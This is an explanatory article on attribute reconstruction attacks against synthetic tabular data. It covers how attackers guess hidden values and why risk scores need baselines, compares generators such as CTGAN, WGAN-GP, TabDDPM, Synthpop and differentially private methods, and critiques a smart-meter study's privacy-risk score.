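# Attribute reconstruction attacks on synthetic tabular data: how risk scores are built and why generators score differently

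## How an attacker completes a record from synthetic data

Synthetic tabular data are artificial records with the same columns as a real table, drawn from a model fitted to that table. A hospital might fit such a model to its patient files and publish ten thousand invented patients in place of the real ones. The invented patients should have roughly the same ages, diagnoses and links between the two as the real patients, so that a researcher can study them without seeing anyone's file. The generator is the model or procedure that produces the rows, and the release is the published table.

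Demand for synthetic data comes from people who hold useful tables but cannot share them. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cormode, Maddock and colleagues, 2025) gives two standard cases, a company's records of customers and their purchases and a hospital's records of patients and their health conditions. Statistics offices have the same problem with survey and census files. Researchers who want direct access to some US federal data must be citizens, submit a proposal, complete a background check and work in a secure environment (Hu and Bowen, *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection*, 2023), whereas a synthetic file can be posted on a website.

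Synthetic data is about thirty years old as an idea and grew out of multiple imputation, a technique for filling gaps in survey data with plausible values drawn from a model. A partially synthetic table replaces only the sensitive values, so each row still corresponds to a real person, while a fully synthetic table replaces every value. Even a fully synthetic table may leak information about the people in the source data if it closely resembles that data, as it must to be a good substitute. Hu and Bowen quote a 2023 funding request in which the US National Science Foundation overlooked this risk and assumed that fully synthetic data is anonymous because "synthetic records do not correspond with real ones."

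### The attack and what the attacker holds

In a reconstruction attack (many papers call it attribute inference) someone who knows part of a real person's record uses the release to guess the rest. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, a survey with its own benchmark, write this as a function. Let $D_{\text{train}}$ be the real table, with one row per person, and let $D_{\text{syn}}$ be the release that the generator makes from it. The columns fall into two groups, the known attributes $Q$ and the hidden attributes $H$. For a target person $i$, the attack is

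$$f:(D_{\text{syn}},\,x_i^{Q})\longmapsto \hat{x}_i^{H}$$

where $x_i^{Q}$ is the known part of the target's record and $\hat{x}_i^{H}$ is the guess at the hidden part.

The known attributes, or quasi-identifiers, are details such as age, sex and postcode, which an attacker can plausibly get from voter rolls or social media. Beyond these, the attacker has only the released synthetic data, and cannot see the real table, any other person's real record, or the generator's parameters and random seed. This attacker is weak by the standards of computer security but realistic for a file that anybody can download.

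Three other attacks are easy to confuse with this one. In membership inference, the attacker already has a complete record and wants to know only whether the generator was trained on it. In model inversion, the attacker queries a trained classifier and works backwards from its outputs to a person's attributes. In reconstruction from published totals, the attacker takes tables of counts, such as census tables, and solves for individual records that would add up to those counts.

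### Three ways of guessing

Suppose a hospital publishes these eight synthetic patients. The table is invented, and far smaller than any real release.

| Row | Age | Sex | District | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30s | F | North | no |
| 2 | 30s | M | North | no |
| 3 | 30s | F | South | no |
| 4 | 50s | M | North | yes |
| 5 | 50s | M | North | yes |
| 6 | 50s | M | North | no |
| 7 | 70s | F | South | yes |
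| 8 | 70s | M | South | yes |

The simplest attack is a lookup. The target is a man in his 50s from the North. Rows 4, 5 and 6 match him on all three known attributes, and two of them have diabetes, so the attacker guesses that he does too. *A Review of Privacy Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Data Generation* (Trudslev, Lissandrini and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal score for this attack, called ZCAP. It is the share of matching rows that carry the correct hidden value, calculated for each real person and then averaged over everyone. If this man does have diabetes, he contributes 2/3.

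No row matches a woman in her 70s from the North. ZCAP gives her a zero, the same score she would get if every matching row were wrong. A release with few matches therefore gets a low risk score, regardless of why there are so few.

The attacker can instead use the nearest record. GCAP, a variant of the score, counts how many known attributes differ and uses the rows with the fewest differences. Rows 1 and 7 each differ from the woman in one attribute, but row 1 gives the guess "no" and row 7 gives "yes". The attacker might break the tie by entering age in years (say, 35, 55 and 75) and measuring straight-line distance. Row 7 is then nearest, because a forty-year age difference outweighs a difference in district. But if the attacker first rescales age to run from 0 to 1 and codes each district as its own 0/1 column, row 1 is nearest and the guess changes to "no", even though the released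 data are the same.

The third method treats the release as training data. The attacker fits a classifier that predicts diabetes from age, sex and district, then applies it to the target. Any classifier will do. Naive Bayes, which Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, used for this purpose, is simple enough to work by hand. For each possible hidden value $s$ it multiplies the overall frequency of $s$ by the frequency of each known attribute among rows with that value:

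$$\text{score}(s)=\Pr[s]\cdot\Pr[\text{70s}\mid s]\cdot\Pr[\text{F}\mid s]\cdot\Pr[\text{North}\mid s]$$

Adding one to every count keeps a combination that never occurs from forcing the product to zero. There are four rows with diabetes and four without, so $\Pr[s]$ is 1/2 either way. Then

$$\text{score(yes)}=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac37\cdot\tfrac26\cdot\tfrac36=\tfrac1{28},\qquad \text{score(no)}=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac17\cdot\tfrac36\cdot\tfrac46=\tfrac1{42}$$

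and the odds are 3 to 2 for diabetes. The attacker guesses "yes" with 60% confidence, for a woman who matches no row at all. What tips the balance is that both patients in their 70s have the disease. The classifier draws on all eight rows at once, which helps with real tables, where a target described by ten attributes may have no exact match.

### Why a score needs a baseline guess

Suppose 100 people in a table of 1,000 have a disease. An attacker who answers "no" for everyone is right 90% of the time but identifies none of the patients. A second attacker flags 180 people, 80 of them correctly, and is right about 880 people in total, or 88%. Despite the lower accuracy, the second attacker has found 80% of the patients, and someone on that list is over four times as likely to have the disease as a person picked at random from the table.

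So accuracy means little until it stands next to a baseline guess, one that the attacker could have made without the attack. Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, express the comparison as

$$PI=\frac{P_{\text{atk}}-P_{\text{base}}}{1-P_{\text{base}}}$$

where $P_{\text{atk}}$ is the precision of the attack (the share of its guesses that are right) and $P_{\text{base}}$ is the precision of the baseline on the same people. An attack that goes from 50% to 75% scores 0.5, and so does one that goes from 94% to 97%.

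The US Census Bureau redesigned its privacy protection for the 2020 census after an internal team used published totals from the previous census to infer people's race and ethnicity. With perfect data on names and addresses, the team achieved 75% precision and 64% recall, but it did not compare these results with a baseline. Francis later achieved the same precision and 98% recall by assigning everybody the majority race and ethnicity of their census block. The Bureau's researchers then built a new attack and reported its results separately for people who differ from their block's majority. For one narrow group, about 3.3 million people in the best case for the attacker, it reached 95% precision. Francis and Wagner accept this as a real vulnerability, though a much smaller one than the Bureau had first described.

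Research on trained models has the same problem. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tested several published attacks that query a classifier to recover an attribute of someone in its training data. Always guessing the most common value beat three of the attacks in three of four settings. For race in a US census dataset, that guess was right 78% of the time, while the three attacks were right 65%, 6% and 6% of the time.

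They also ran a stronger baseline, imputation, which gave their paper its title. Imputation picks the most probable hidden value given the known attributes, using a sample from the same population and no access to the model. On the race question it was right 82% of the time. One attack did better, at 83%, and it had imputation built in. Golob and colleagues extend the point to released tables, where fitting a standard imputation program to the release is essentially a reconstruction attack. The only difference is that the attacker uses it to recover values the owner withheld, rather than values that went missing.

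### Population inference and memorization

An attack that is mostly imputation may reveal nothing specific to the people in the table. In the invented release, the attacker guessed that the woman in her 70s has diabetes because older patients there tend to have it. This is population inference, because the attacker would make the same guess about any woman of her age and district, including one who has never been to that hospital.

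Suppose instead that the real table contains exactly one man in his 30s from the South with diabetes, and that the generator tends to copy unusual records. The synthetic table then gains a ninth row (30s, M, South, yes), and a lookup gives the right answer for him. If the owner deletes his record and refits the generator, that row disappears. His nearest neighbours are then rows 2, 3 and 8, two of which have "no" for diabetes, so the attacker wrongly guesses "no". Leakage that exists only because the owner used his record is called memorization.

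A single correct guess could come from memorization or population inference. The usual way to tell them apart is to repeat the attack on a control group, people from the same population whose records were not used in fitting. Francis and Wagner apply this test to a well-known attack on a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin, in which the attacker guesses a patient's genetic marker. The attack beat guesses from overall frequencies by 22%. It did only 3% better on patients in the training data than on patients outside it, so nearly all of the 22% was population inference. Some of the risk scores discussed later include a control group, and one benchmark reports the difference between the two groups as a memorization gap. The control people must be independent of those in the table. If a man in the control group has a twin in the table, copying the twin's record exposes him as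 well, and memorization will be counted as population inference.

Researchers disagree about whether population inference harms anyone's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, argue that it does not. They give the example of Mr. S., a 40-year-old smoker. Anyone who knows that he smokes can infer that he has a raised risk of cancer, because medical studies established the link before he was born. They write that counting this inference as a breach is "to define science to be a privacy attack", and that nobody could release useful data under that standard. Francis and Wagner agree, but they concede that a dataset linking smoking to medical costs can raise the premiums of smokers who are not in it. They call this a harm, but not a violation of those people's privacy.

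Cormode takes the attacker's point of view. Someone who now has good reason to believe that a neighbour has a certain illness does not care whether the neighbour took part in the study. This fits an older definition by the statistician Tore Dalenius, under which a disclosure occurs if the release lets someone determine a person's value more accurately than before. Cormode's experiment used counts under differential privacy, a formal limit on how much any one person's record can change the output. A classifier built from those noisy counts predicted attributes such as occupation about as well for people held out of the data as for people in it. The noise hid individual people but was too small to hide the pattern. Most attackers could not have found the pattern themselves. Nobody would pay for a large genetic study just to learn one neighbour's secret, but free statistics make that expense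 unnecessary.

The two sides agree about the experiments but compare the release with different alternatives. Bun and the co-signers ask what would change if one person's record had been left out of the table, which is the right question for choosing between generators or deciding whether to take part in a survey. Cormode asks what would change if the table had never appeared. An owner deciding whether to publish at all has to answer both questions.

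Jayaraman and Evans show that access to a trained model can help an attacker who starts with little data. In their experiment, the attacker picked the 100 hospital patients most likely to be Hispanic. Random picks would be right about 28 times. With 5,000 records from the same population, imputation alone got 62 right, and the trained model added almost nothing. With only 50 records, imputation got 24 right, while an attack that also used the model's internal activations got 50. A synthetic release could help such an attacker even more, since it supplies thousands of rows that imitate the population.

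The researchers also tried removing exposed people from the training data. On average, the attack on the model's internals exposed 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation had missed. After the researchers deleted those patients' records and retrained the model, 23 of the 39 were still exposed, and 11 previously safe patients became exposed. Refusing to hand over a record can protect a person from memorization, but the only protection against population inference is for the owner to release less.

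## How CTGAN, WGAN-GP and other generators produce records

All generators use real records, but in different ways. Synthpop copies individual values from the real table. TabDDPM trains a neural network to remove noise from corrupted copies of real rows, while MST generates rows using only a set of counts computed from the table. In CTGAN and WGAN-GP, the network that generates the synthetic rows never receives real rows and learns from the feedback of a second network that does.

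### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a row. The discriminator $D$ takes a row and estimates the probability that it is real.

Training alternates between the two. The discriminator receives real and generated rows with labels, and training adjusts its weights so that it classifies them better. Its weights then stay fixed while training adjusts the generator network, so that the discriminator gives the generated rows higher probabilities. Formally, the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

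$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_r}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim P_g}[\log(1-D(\tilde x))]$$

Here $P_r$ is the distribution of real rows $x$, $P_g$ is the distribution of generated rows $\tilde x=G(z)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average.

*Generative Adversarial Networks for Synthetic Data Generation* (Little, Elliot and colleagues, 2021) points out that the generator network starts from noise and has no access to the original data. It receives a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each value of a generated row to raise the discriminator's output. If most real patients in their 70s have diabetes and most generated ones do not, the gradient pushes the diabetes value for the generated patients towards "yes". The gradient depends on the discriminator's weights, which training fits directly to the real records. The generator therefore learns about real records indirectly,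 but a discriminator that had fitted one unusual record very closely could still draw generated rows towards it.

GANs are hard to train. If the discriminator becomes too good, its output is close to 0 for every generated row and barely changes when the row changes, so the gradient vanishes. The generator network may also produce little besides a few rows that score well, a failure called mode collapse.

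### The WGAN-GP loss

The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) addresses the vanishing gradient by changing what the second network measures. This network, now called the critic, gives each row an unbounded score. The difference between its average scores for real and generated rows estimates the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. Under mild assumptions, this distance changes smoothly as the generated rows approach the real ones, so the gradient stays useful.

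The estimate is valid only if the critic's score never changes by more than one unit per unit of distance between rows (the 1-Lipschitz condition). Otherwise the critic could widen the difference without limit by multiplying all its scores. The first WGAN enforced the condition by clipping every weight to a small range. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, showed that clipped critics learn overly simple functions, and that their gradients grow or shrink exponentially from layer to layer unless someone tunes the range carefully. They replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, the "GP" in WGAN-GP. The critic minimises

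$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim P_g}[D(\tilde x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_r}[D(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\lVert\nabla_{\hat x}D(\hat x)\rVert_2-1)^2\big]$$

The first two terms fall when the critic scores real rows $x$ above generated rows $\tilde x$. The third term is the penalty, computed at $\hat x=ux+(1-u)\tilde x$, a random point on the line between a real row and a generated one, with $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The gradient of the critic's score at that point is $\nabla_{\hat x}D(\hat x)$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is its length. The penalty is zero when the length is 1 and grows as the length moves away from 1 in either direction. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and Gulrajani and colleagues used 10 throughout. They updated the critic five times for each update of the generator network, whose loss is $-\mathbb{E}[D(G(z))]$.

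"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" tested stability by training 200 randomly drawn network designs on small images, once with the WGAN-GP loss and once with the original GAN loss. At a middling threshold of image quality, 147 designs succeeded only with WGAN-GP, 42 with both losses, 11 with neither, and none only with the original loss.

### What CTGAN adds

Tabular data poses problems that images don't. *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2019) reports that 57 of the 123 numeric columns in eight real datasets had more than one peak. In 636 of the 1,048 categorical columns, a single category filled more than 90% of the rows. The paper's generator, CTGAN, adds three features to handle such columns.

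Mode-specific normalization handles numeric columns. Neural networks work best with inputs in a small range, and the usual fix is to rescale the whole column to run from −1 to 1, which squeezes a column with several peaks badly. CTGAN instead fits a mixture of bell curves to the column and describes each value by the curve it belongs to and its position within that curve. Suppose wages cluster around \$20,000 and \$60,000, and the upper cluster has a standard deviation of \$10,000. CTGAN would normally encode a wage of \$70,000 as "upper cluster" plus the number

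$$\alpha=\frac{70{,}000-60{,}000}{4\times10{,}000}=0.25$$

CTGAN handles rare categories with a conditional vector and training-by-sampling. At each step it picks one categorical column at random, then one value from that column. The conditional vector passes this choice to the generator network, and an extra term in the loss penalises generated rows that lack the chosen value. The chance of picking a value is proportional to the logarithm of its count, so rare values are picked more often than their frequency in the data. With 990 people marked "no" for a disease and 10 marked "yes", the logarithms are about 6.9 and 2.3, so CTGAN picks "yes" a quarter of the time. The real rows passed to the critic are drawn from those with the chosen value, so whenever CTGAN picks this column, each of the ten patients is about 33 times as likely to reach the critic as each of the other 990 people. When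 CTGAN generates the data for release, it samples values at their real frequencies, so about 1% of rows have the disease.

The third addition, packing, guards against mode collapse by having the critic score ten rows together instead of one at a time. If the generator network keeps producing the same convincing row, each copy might pass as real on its own, but ten copies together don't look like ten real rows.

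Xu and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing or replacing it, then training classifiers on the synthetic data and testing them on real data. Replacing mode-specific normalization with ordinary rescaling lowered performance by 25.7 percentage points. Removing the logarithmic sampling lowered it by 17.8 points, and removing both the sampling and the conditional vector lowered it by 36.5. The choice of loss function mattered much less. Returning to the original GAN loss while keeping packing lowered performance by 5.2 points, and removing packing while keeping the WGAN-GP loss raised it by 1.75 points.

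CTGAN itself uses the WGAN-GP loss, so a study that compares "CTGAN" with "WGAN-GP" is comparing other parts of the generators, such as network design and training settings. The name WGAN-GP doesn't specify most of these. In *Evaluating Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs in Synthetic Smart Grid Data* (Catarino, Melo and colleagues, 2025), the WGAN-GP has three-layer networks that train for 100 passes over the data in batches of 32, while CTGAN trains for 300 passes in batches of 500. The WGAN-GP at first produced only the majority class, so the researchers added loss terms that reward variety and penalise a wrong class ratio. CTGAN uses its conditional vector for this purpose.

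CTGAN calculates its bell curves and category counts directly from the real table. It uses both when it writes the synthetic rows, so these additions give the GAN some access to real data.

Other tabular GANs change the network design. Little and colleagues describe TableGAN, which uses an image-style network and adds a third network, a classifier, to learn which combinations of values make sense. MedGAN, made for health records, combines a GAN with an autoencoder, a network that compresses rows and then restores them.

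### TVAE and diffusion

Xu and colleagues also built TVAE, a variational autoencoder that encodes columns in the same way as CTGAN but has no critic. An encoder network converts each real row $r$ into a distribution over a short list of numbers $z$. A decoder network receives a draw from that distribution and has to give the original row back. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid r)}[\log p(r\mid z)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid r)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

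where $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(r\mid z)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the original row. The second term measures how far $q$ is from a standard normal distribution and keeps it close. After training, the owner can discard the encoder, feed the decoder standard normal noise and collect new rows. Here the network that writes the rows meets real people directly, since the loss compares its output with each real row, value by value. Training is steadier than a GAN's, though Golob and colleagues note that TVAE may under-represent rare groups of values.

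Diffusion models also train directly on real rows, but on damaged copies of them. Kotelnikov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *TabDDPM*, adapted the method from images to tables. TabDDPM first transforms each numeric column so that its values follow a bell curve. It then takes a real row, picks a step $t$ at random and adds the amount of noise that belongs to that step. For the numeric values $x_0$ the damaged version is

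$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\xi$$

where $\xi$ is random normal noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, by which point almost nothing of the person's data remains. A categorical value keeps its original category with probability $\bar\alpha_t$, and otherwise TabDDPM redraws it at random from all the categories.

The network receives the damaged row and the step number. For numeric columns it predicts the noise $\xi$, and its loss is the squared error $\lVert\xi-\xi_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$, where $\xi_\theta$ is the prediction. For categorical columns it predicts the original category. The noise in each column is independent, but the network predicts all columns together, so it can use a patient's age and sex to predict whether a damaged diabetes entry should be "yes". To produce a new row, TabDDPM starts from pure noise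 and applies the network 100 or 1,000 times, removing a little noise each time.

The network processes many damaged copies of each person's record. Kotelnikov and colleagues trained for at least 5,000 batches of at least 256 rows, which comes to at least about 2,600 copies of each record in their smallest training table of 491 people.

TabDDPM is still a common starting point. *Usefulness of Quantile-Aware Diffusion Modeling for Highly Imbalanced Tabular Data* (2026) keeps TabDDPM's architecture and changes only the numeric part of the loss. Catarino and colleagues use a related but simpler diffusion model, with a three-layer network, 100 steps and a second output for the class label.

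Catarino and colleagues also use plain noise injection, which adds noise as diffusion does but never removes it. Each numeric value receives normally distributed noise scaled to the spread of its column, so every output row is a noisy copy of one real row. Two older methods in the benchmark by Golob and colleagues leave even more of the real table intact. Rank swapping exchanges values in some columns between people who are close together in a sorted list and leaves the other columns unchanged. Cell suppression deletes everyone whose combination of key attributes is too rare (shared by fewer than five people in their experiments) and publishes the other rows unchanged.

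### Sequential trees

Synthpop, a package for the statistical language R, involves no neural network. By default it builds the release one column at a time. Chapelle and Sedki (2026), in *Sequential versus fully conditional specification for tree-based synthesis of health data*, set out the procedure exactly:

1. Fill the first column by drawing values at random, with replacement, from the same column of the real table.
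2. For the next column, fit a decision tree to the real data that predicts this column from the earlier ones. The tree sorts people into groups, called leaves, by questions such as "over 60?" and "lives in the North?"
3. Send each synthetic row down the tree to its leaf, pick one of the real people in that leaf at random, and copy that person's value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every column is full.

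If the leaf for people over 60 in the North holds five real patients, four with diabetes, a synthetic row that reaches it gets "yes" for diabetes with probability 4/5. Without further processing, each value in the release is copied from a real person, but a row usually combines values from several people because each column has its own tree and random draw.

The minimum leaf size controls how closely the release follows the real table. If each leaf holds a single person, a synthetic row that lands there always takes that person's value. If the tree has only one leaf, the new column has no connection to the others. *A goodness of fit approach to select the optimal visit sequence* (2026) uses a minimum of 50 as a compromise. The order of the columns also matters, but it is hard to choose because even 12 columns allow 479 million orders.

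Nowok, Raab and Dibben (2016) provide two further controls in *synthpop*. One adds a little random variation to numeric values so that an unusual real income does not appear unchanged. The other deletes synthetic rows that are unique and identical to a unique real person's row. They also show that trees can miss hard rules. In their Polish survey data, none of the 57 boys under 18 was married, but the synthetic version contained two married boys, and the user had to supply the rule by hand.

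Adversarial random forests (ARF), another tree method, train a forest of decision trees to tell real rows from synthetic ones, use its leaves to make better synthetic rows, and repeat. ARF has no generator network and draws new rows from the distribution of real values within the leaves.

### Differential privacy

None of these generators, in its standard form, satisfies differential privacy. A randomised procedure $M$ is ε-differentially private if, for any two tables $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and for any set $S$ of possible releases,

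$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

The privacy budget ε limits how much the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person can make a given release at most 1.1 times as likely. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee. Many generators satisfy a slightly looser version that adds a tiny constant δ to the bound. For example, *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) runs AIM with δ set to one in a billion.

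Data owners usually meet the definition by adding noise to counts. Suppose 12 people in a district have a certain disease, and one more person would make it 13. If the owner adds noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell shape) with scale 1/ε, no published number is more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely under one count as under the other. Publishing a second table uses more of the privacy budget, and the amounts used add up. Further calculation on the noisy counts uses none, so the owner can fit any model to them and draw as many synthetic rows from it as needed.

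### Generators built on noisy tables

Counting every combination of values in a table is impractical because even ten columns with ten categories each have ten billion combinations. Nearly all of them would be empty, and the noise would overwhelm the data. Generators based on counts therefore keep only small cross-tabulations, such as age by diabetes, and need a rule for choosing them.

PrivBayes uses a Bayesian network, in which each column depends directly on a few others, called its parents:

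$$\Pr[x_1,\dots,x_d]\approx\prod_{j=1}^{d}\Pr[x_j\mid\text{parents of }x_j]$$

With two parents and ten categories per column, each table has only 1,000 cells. PrivBayes picks parents that are highly informative about the column. That choice depends on the real data, so it needs protection too. *Faking feature importance* (2022) explains how the owner divides the budget between choosing the network and estimating its tables. PrivBayes then fills in rows column by column, much as Synthpop does, but it draws from noisy tables and uses at most a few earlier columns. The Python package DataSynthesizer includes a version of it, and Israel used PrivBayes to release its national registry of live births.

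MST grew out of the winning entry in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. *Winning the NIST Contest* (2021) divides the work into choosing the tables, measuring them with noise and generating rows. MST links the columns in a maximum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all columns without a loop and has the greatest total strength. With 25 columns there are 300 possible pairs, and the tree keeps 24. Private-PGM then finds a distribution that fits the noisy tables, and MST draws the release from it. If the tree links age to diabetes and diabetes to district, the release can reflect a connection between age and district only so far as it runs through diabetes. *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms* (2023) found that MST, run on US survey data with ε at 10, missed some of the constraints on children's records.

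AIM, introduced by McKenna, Mullins and colleagues in *AIM* (2022), chooses which tables to measure as it goes. According to *Bounding the Excess Risk for Linear Models* (2024), it starts with a rough model and compares the model's tables with the real ones. It picks a table at random, favouring those the model reproduces badly, then measures it with noise, refits the model and repeats the process. The tables may cover more than two columns, up to a limit on the size of the model. If progress stalls, AIM uses more of its privacy budget per round to reduce the noise. *PRISMA* (2026), a system for synthetic car data, uses AIM because it performed best in a benchmark of such methods.

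Golob and colleagues test three more generators of this kind. MWEM-PGM also adds one badly reproduced table per round, but uses only two-column tables. PrivSyn edits a set of synthetic rows until their counts match the noisy ones, without fitting an overall model. PrivateGSD uses a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines synthetic rows and keeps the sets that best match the noisy counts.

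Neural networks can also satisfy differential privacy. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits how much each record can influence a training step and adds noise to every step. Xu and colleagues argue that this is easier for a GAN than for TVAE, because in a GAN only the critic handles real rows. But CTGAN's bell curves and category counts also need protection, and Cormode and colleagues report that the private version, DP-CTGAN, has to simplify both.

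Whatever the method, the release can contain only what the generator has stored.

| Generator | What it stores | How it meets the real records | Structure it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | Weights of the generator network | Through the critic's gradients | Flexible in principle; prone to losing rare values |
| CTGAN | Network weights, bell curves for numeric columns, category counts | Through the critic's gradients, plus curves and counts taken directly from the table | As WGAN-GP, with better coverage of rare categories and columns with several peaks |
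| TVAE | Decoder weights, bell curves for numeric columns | Compares its output with each real row | Flexible, but may under-represent rare groups |
| TabDDPM | Weights of the repairing network, column transformations | Repairs many damaged copies of each real row | Flexible, across all columns at once |
| Synthpop | Decision trees with real values in their leaves | Copies values from real people in the matching leaf | Links between each column and all earlier ones, as fine as the leaf size allows |
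| PrivBayes | A network of columns and noisy tables | Counts them, with noise | Links between each column and its few parents |
| MST | Noisy tables for single columns and linked pairs | Counts them, with noise | A tree of two-column links |
| AIM | Noisy tables chosen round by round | Counts them, with noise, over many rounds | Links among small groups of columns, up to a size limit |

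## Smart-meter data and a score measured against noise

A smart meter records a household's electricity use every half hour. Chai, Chadney and colleagues (2024) warn in *Defining ‘Good’* that even a short run of these readings could single out one home. Energy companies want the readings, partly to find out which customers would benefit from a dynamic tariff, where the price changes during the day. Catarino and colleagues tested whether synthetic records could replace the real ones for this purpose, comparing CTGAN, WGAN-GP, a simple diffusion model and Gaussian noise injection.

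Their data come from Low Carbon London, a trial led by the network company UK Power Networks. The London Datastore, the city's open-data site, holds about 167 million readings from 5,567 households, taken between November 2011 and February 2014. Roughly 1,100 of these households spent 2013 on a dynamic tariff with three prices (3.99p, 11.76p and 67.20p per kilowatt-hour) and learned a day ahead when each price would apply. Catarino and colleagues' table has 1,117 households, close to the 1,122 listed for this tariff in *Low Carbon London Project*, the trial's entry in Imperial College London's repository.

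The researchers first reduced each household's half-hourly readings to 24 numbers, including the share of its electricity used at high prices, the share used between 16:00 and 20:00, and the ratio of its peak to its mean. The generators produce these numbers rather than half-hourly readings. Nobody had recorded which households were likely to shift their use when prices change, so the researchers combined the numbers into a single score, along the direction in which households differ most, and labelled the top quarter "responsive".

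Piggott (2015) notes in *Electricity Consumption in a Sample of London Households* that anyone can download the full raw file of these data. These attacks therefore simulate ones on tables that their owners have not published.

### The attack and its score

The hidden attribute is the household's average consumption. The attacker has the release and the household's other features, and fits five regression models to the release: a random forest, gradient boosting (which also combines many decision trees), ridge and lasso (linear formulas that penalise large coefficients) and a neural network. Catarino and colleagues run all five on real test households and keep the one with the lowest mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between guess and truth. They then convert this error into a privacy-risk score:

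$$PRS=\frac{MSE_{\text{noise}}-MSE_{\text{syn}}}{MSE_{\text{noise}}-MSE_{\text{real}}}$$

Here $MSE_{\text{syn}}$ is the attacker's error after training on the release, $MSE_{\text{real}}$ is the error of a random forest trained on the real table, and $MSE_{\text{noise}}$ is the error of a noise baseline. A release scores 1 if it helps the attacker as much as the real table would, and 0 if it helps no more than the noise.

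| Fully synthetic release | Best model | MSE | R² | PRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | Lasso | 0.0191 | −0.010 | 0.16 |
| WGAN-GP | Gradient boosting | 0.0083 | 0.561 | 0.62 |
| Diffusion | Ridge | 0.00035 | 0.982 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian noise | Gradient boosting | 0.00005 | 0.997 | 1.0 |

R² compares the attacker's error with the variance of the hidden attribute:

$$R^2=1-\frac{MSE_{\text{syn}}}{\text{Var}}$$

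The score is 1 for perfect guesses and 0 for an attacker who guesses the mean for every household. A negative score means the attacker would have done better by guessing the mean.

Catarino and colleagues interpret CTGAN's score of 0.16 to mean that its synthetic data leaks 84% less than the raw data, and they recommend CTGAN for public releases where privacy is the priority.

### What a score of 0.16 means

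The meaning of 0.16 depends on the noise error, which Catarino and colleagues neither define nor report. They mention only a "noise baseline" and, once, "noise-shuffled data", but the published figures are enough to estimate the noise error.

The first step is the variance of average consumption among the test households. Rearranging the formula for R² gives

$$\text{Var}=\frac{MSE_{\text{syn}}}{1-R^2}=\frac{0.0191}{1.010}\approx0.0189$$

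from the CTGAN row, and the WGAN-GP row gives the same value.

The second step is the noise error. The real-data error is also missing from the paper, but it must be tiny, because models trained on releases that include the real rows have errors of 0.00027 or less. Setting it to zero leaves $PRS\approx1-MSE_{\text{syn}}/MSE_{\text{noise}}$, and therefore

$$MSE_{\text{noise}}\approx\frac{0.0191}{1-0.16}\approx0.0227\quad\text{(CTGAN)},\qquad\frac{0.0083}{1-0.62}\approx0.0218\quad\text{(WGAN-GP)}$$

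Rounding does not fully explain the gap between the two estimates, so perhaps the researchers computed a new noise error for each release. Either way, the noise error is about 0.022 or 0.023, well above the variance.

Now take an attacker who ignores the release and guesses the mean for everyone. This attacker's error equals the variance, 0.0189, so the score is between $1-0.0189/0.0218\approx0.13$ and $1-0.0189/0.0227\approx0.17$. In other words, knowing nothing about individual households earns a score of about 0.15. The whole scale is close to

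$$PRS\approx0.15+0.85\,R^2$$

which reproduces all four scores in the table to within about 0.02.

CTGAN's score of 0.16 is therefore what an attacker would get after learning only roughly how much an average household uses from the release. Its R² of −0.01 supports the same conclusion without our having to reconstruct the noise error. Lasso had the lowest error of the five models, and even it did slightly worse than predicting the mean.

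The noise baseline may have been a model trained on a table with a shuffled consumption column. Such a model would fit chance patterns and do somewhat worse than guessing the mean, which is consistent with an error of 0.022. The baseline cannot be the Gaussian noise release, whose error is only 0.00005. Random draws from the real column are also unlikely, since their expected error would be twice the variance, about 0.038. If the baseline did use a shuffled column, the score's zero point is an attacker misled by a scrambled table, who would do worse than someone with no table who guessed the average.

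If the baseline is the mean instead of noise, the scores are the R² values, which are about 0 for CTGAN, 0.56 for WGAN-GP and 0.98 for diffusion. The order stays the same, but CTGAN no longer appears to leak a little information. Its synthetic data had no link between average consumption and the other features that an attacker or anyone else could use.

### Releases mixed with real data

Catarino and colleagues also attacked "semi-synthetic" releases, made by adding synthetic rows to the original table. These releases scored 0.99 for CTGAN, WGAN-GP and diffusion, and 1.0 for Gaussian noise.

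We can learn almost nothing about the generators from these scores. A mixed release contains the complete real records, including the hidden attribute, so an attacker who knows a household's other features can find its row and read the hidden value. A mixed release is therefore worse for privacy than a partially synthetic table, in which the owner replaces the sensitive values. Adding real rows raised CTGAN's score from 0.16 to 0.99 because the regression models could then learn from real households.

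A company might reasonably use such a table to train its own models, but publishing it would mean publishing the real data with some extra rows.

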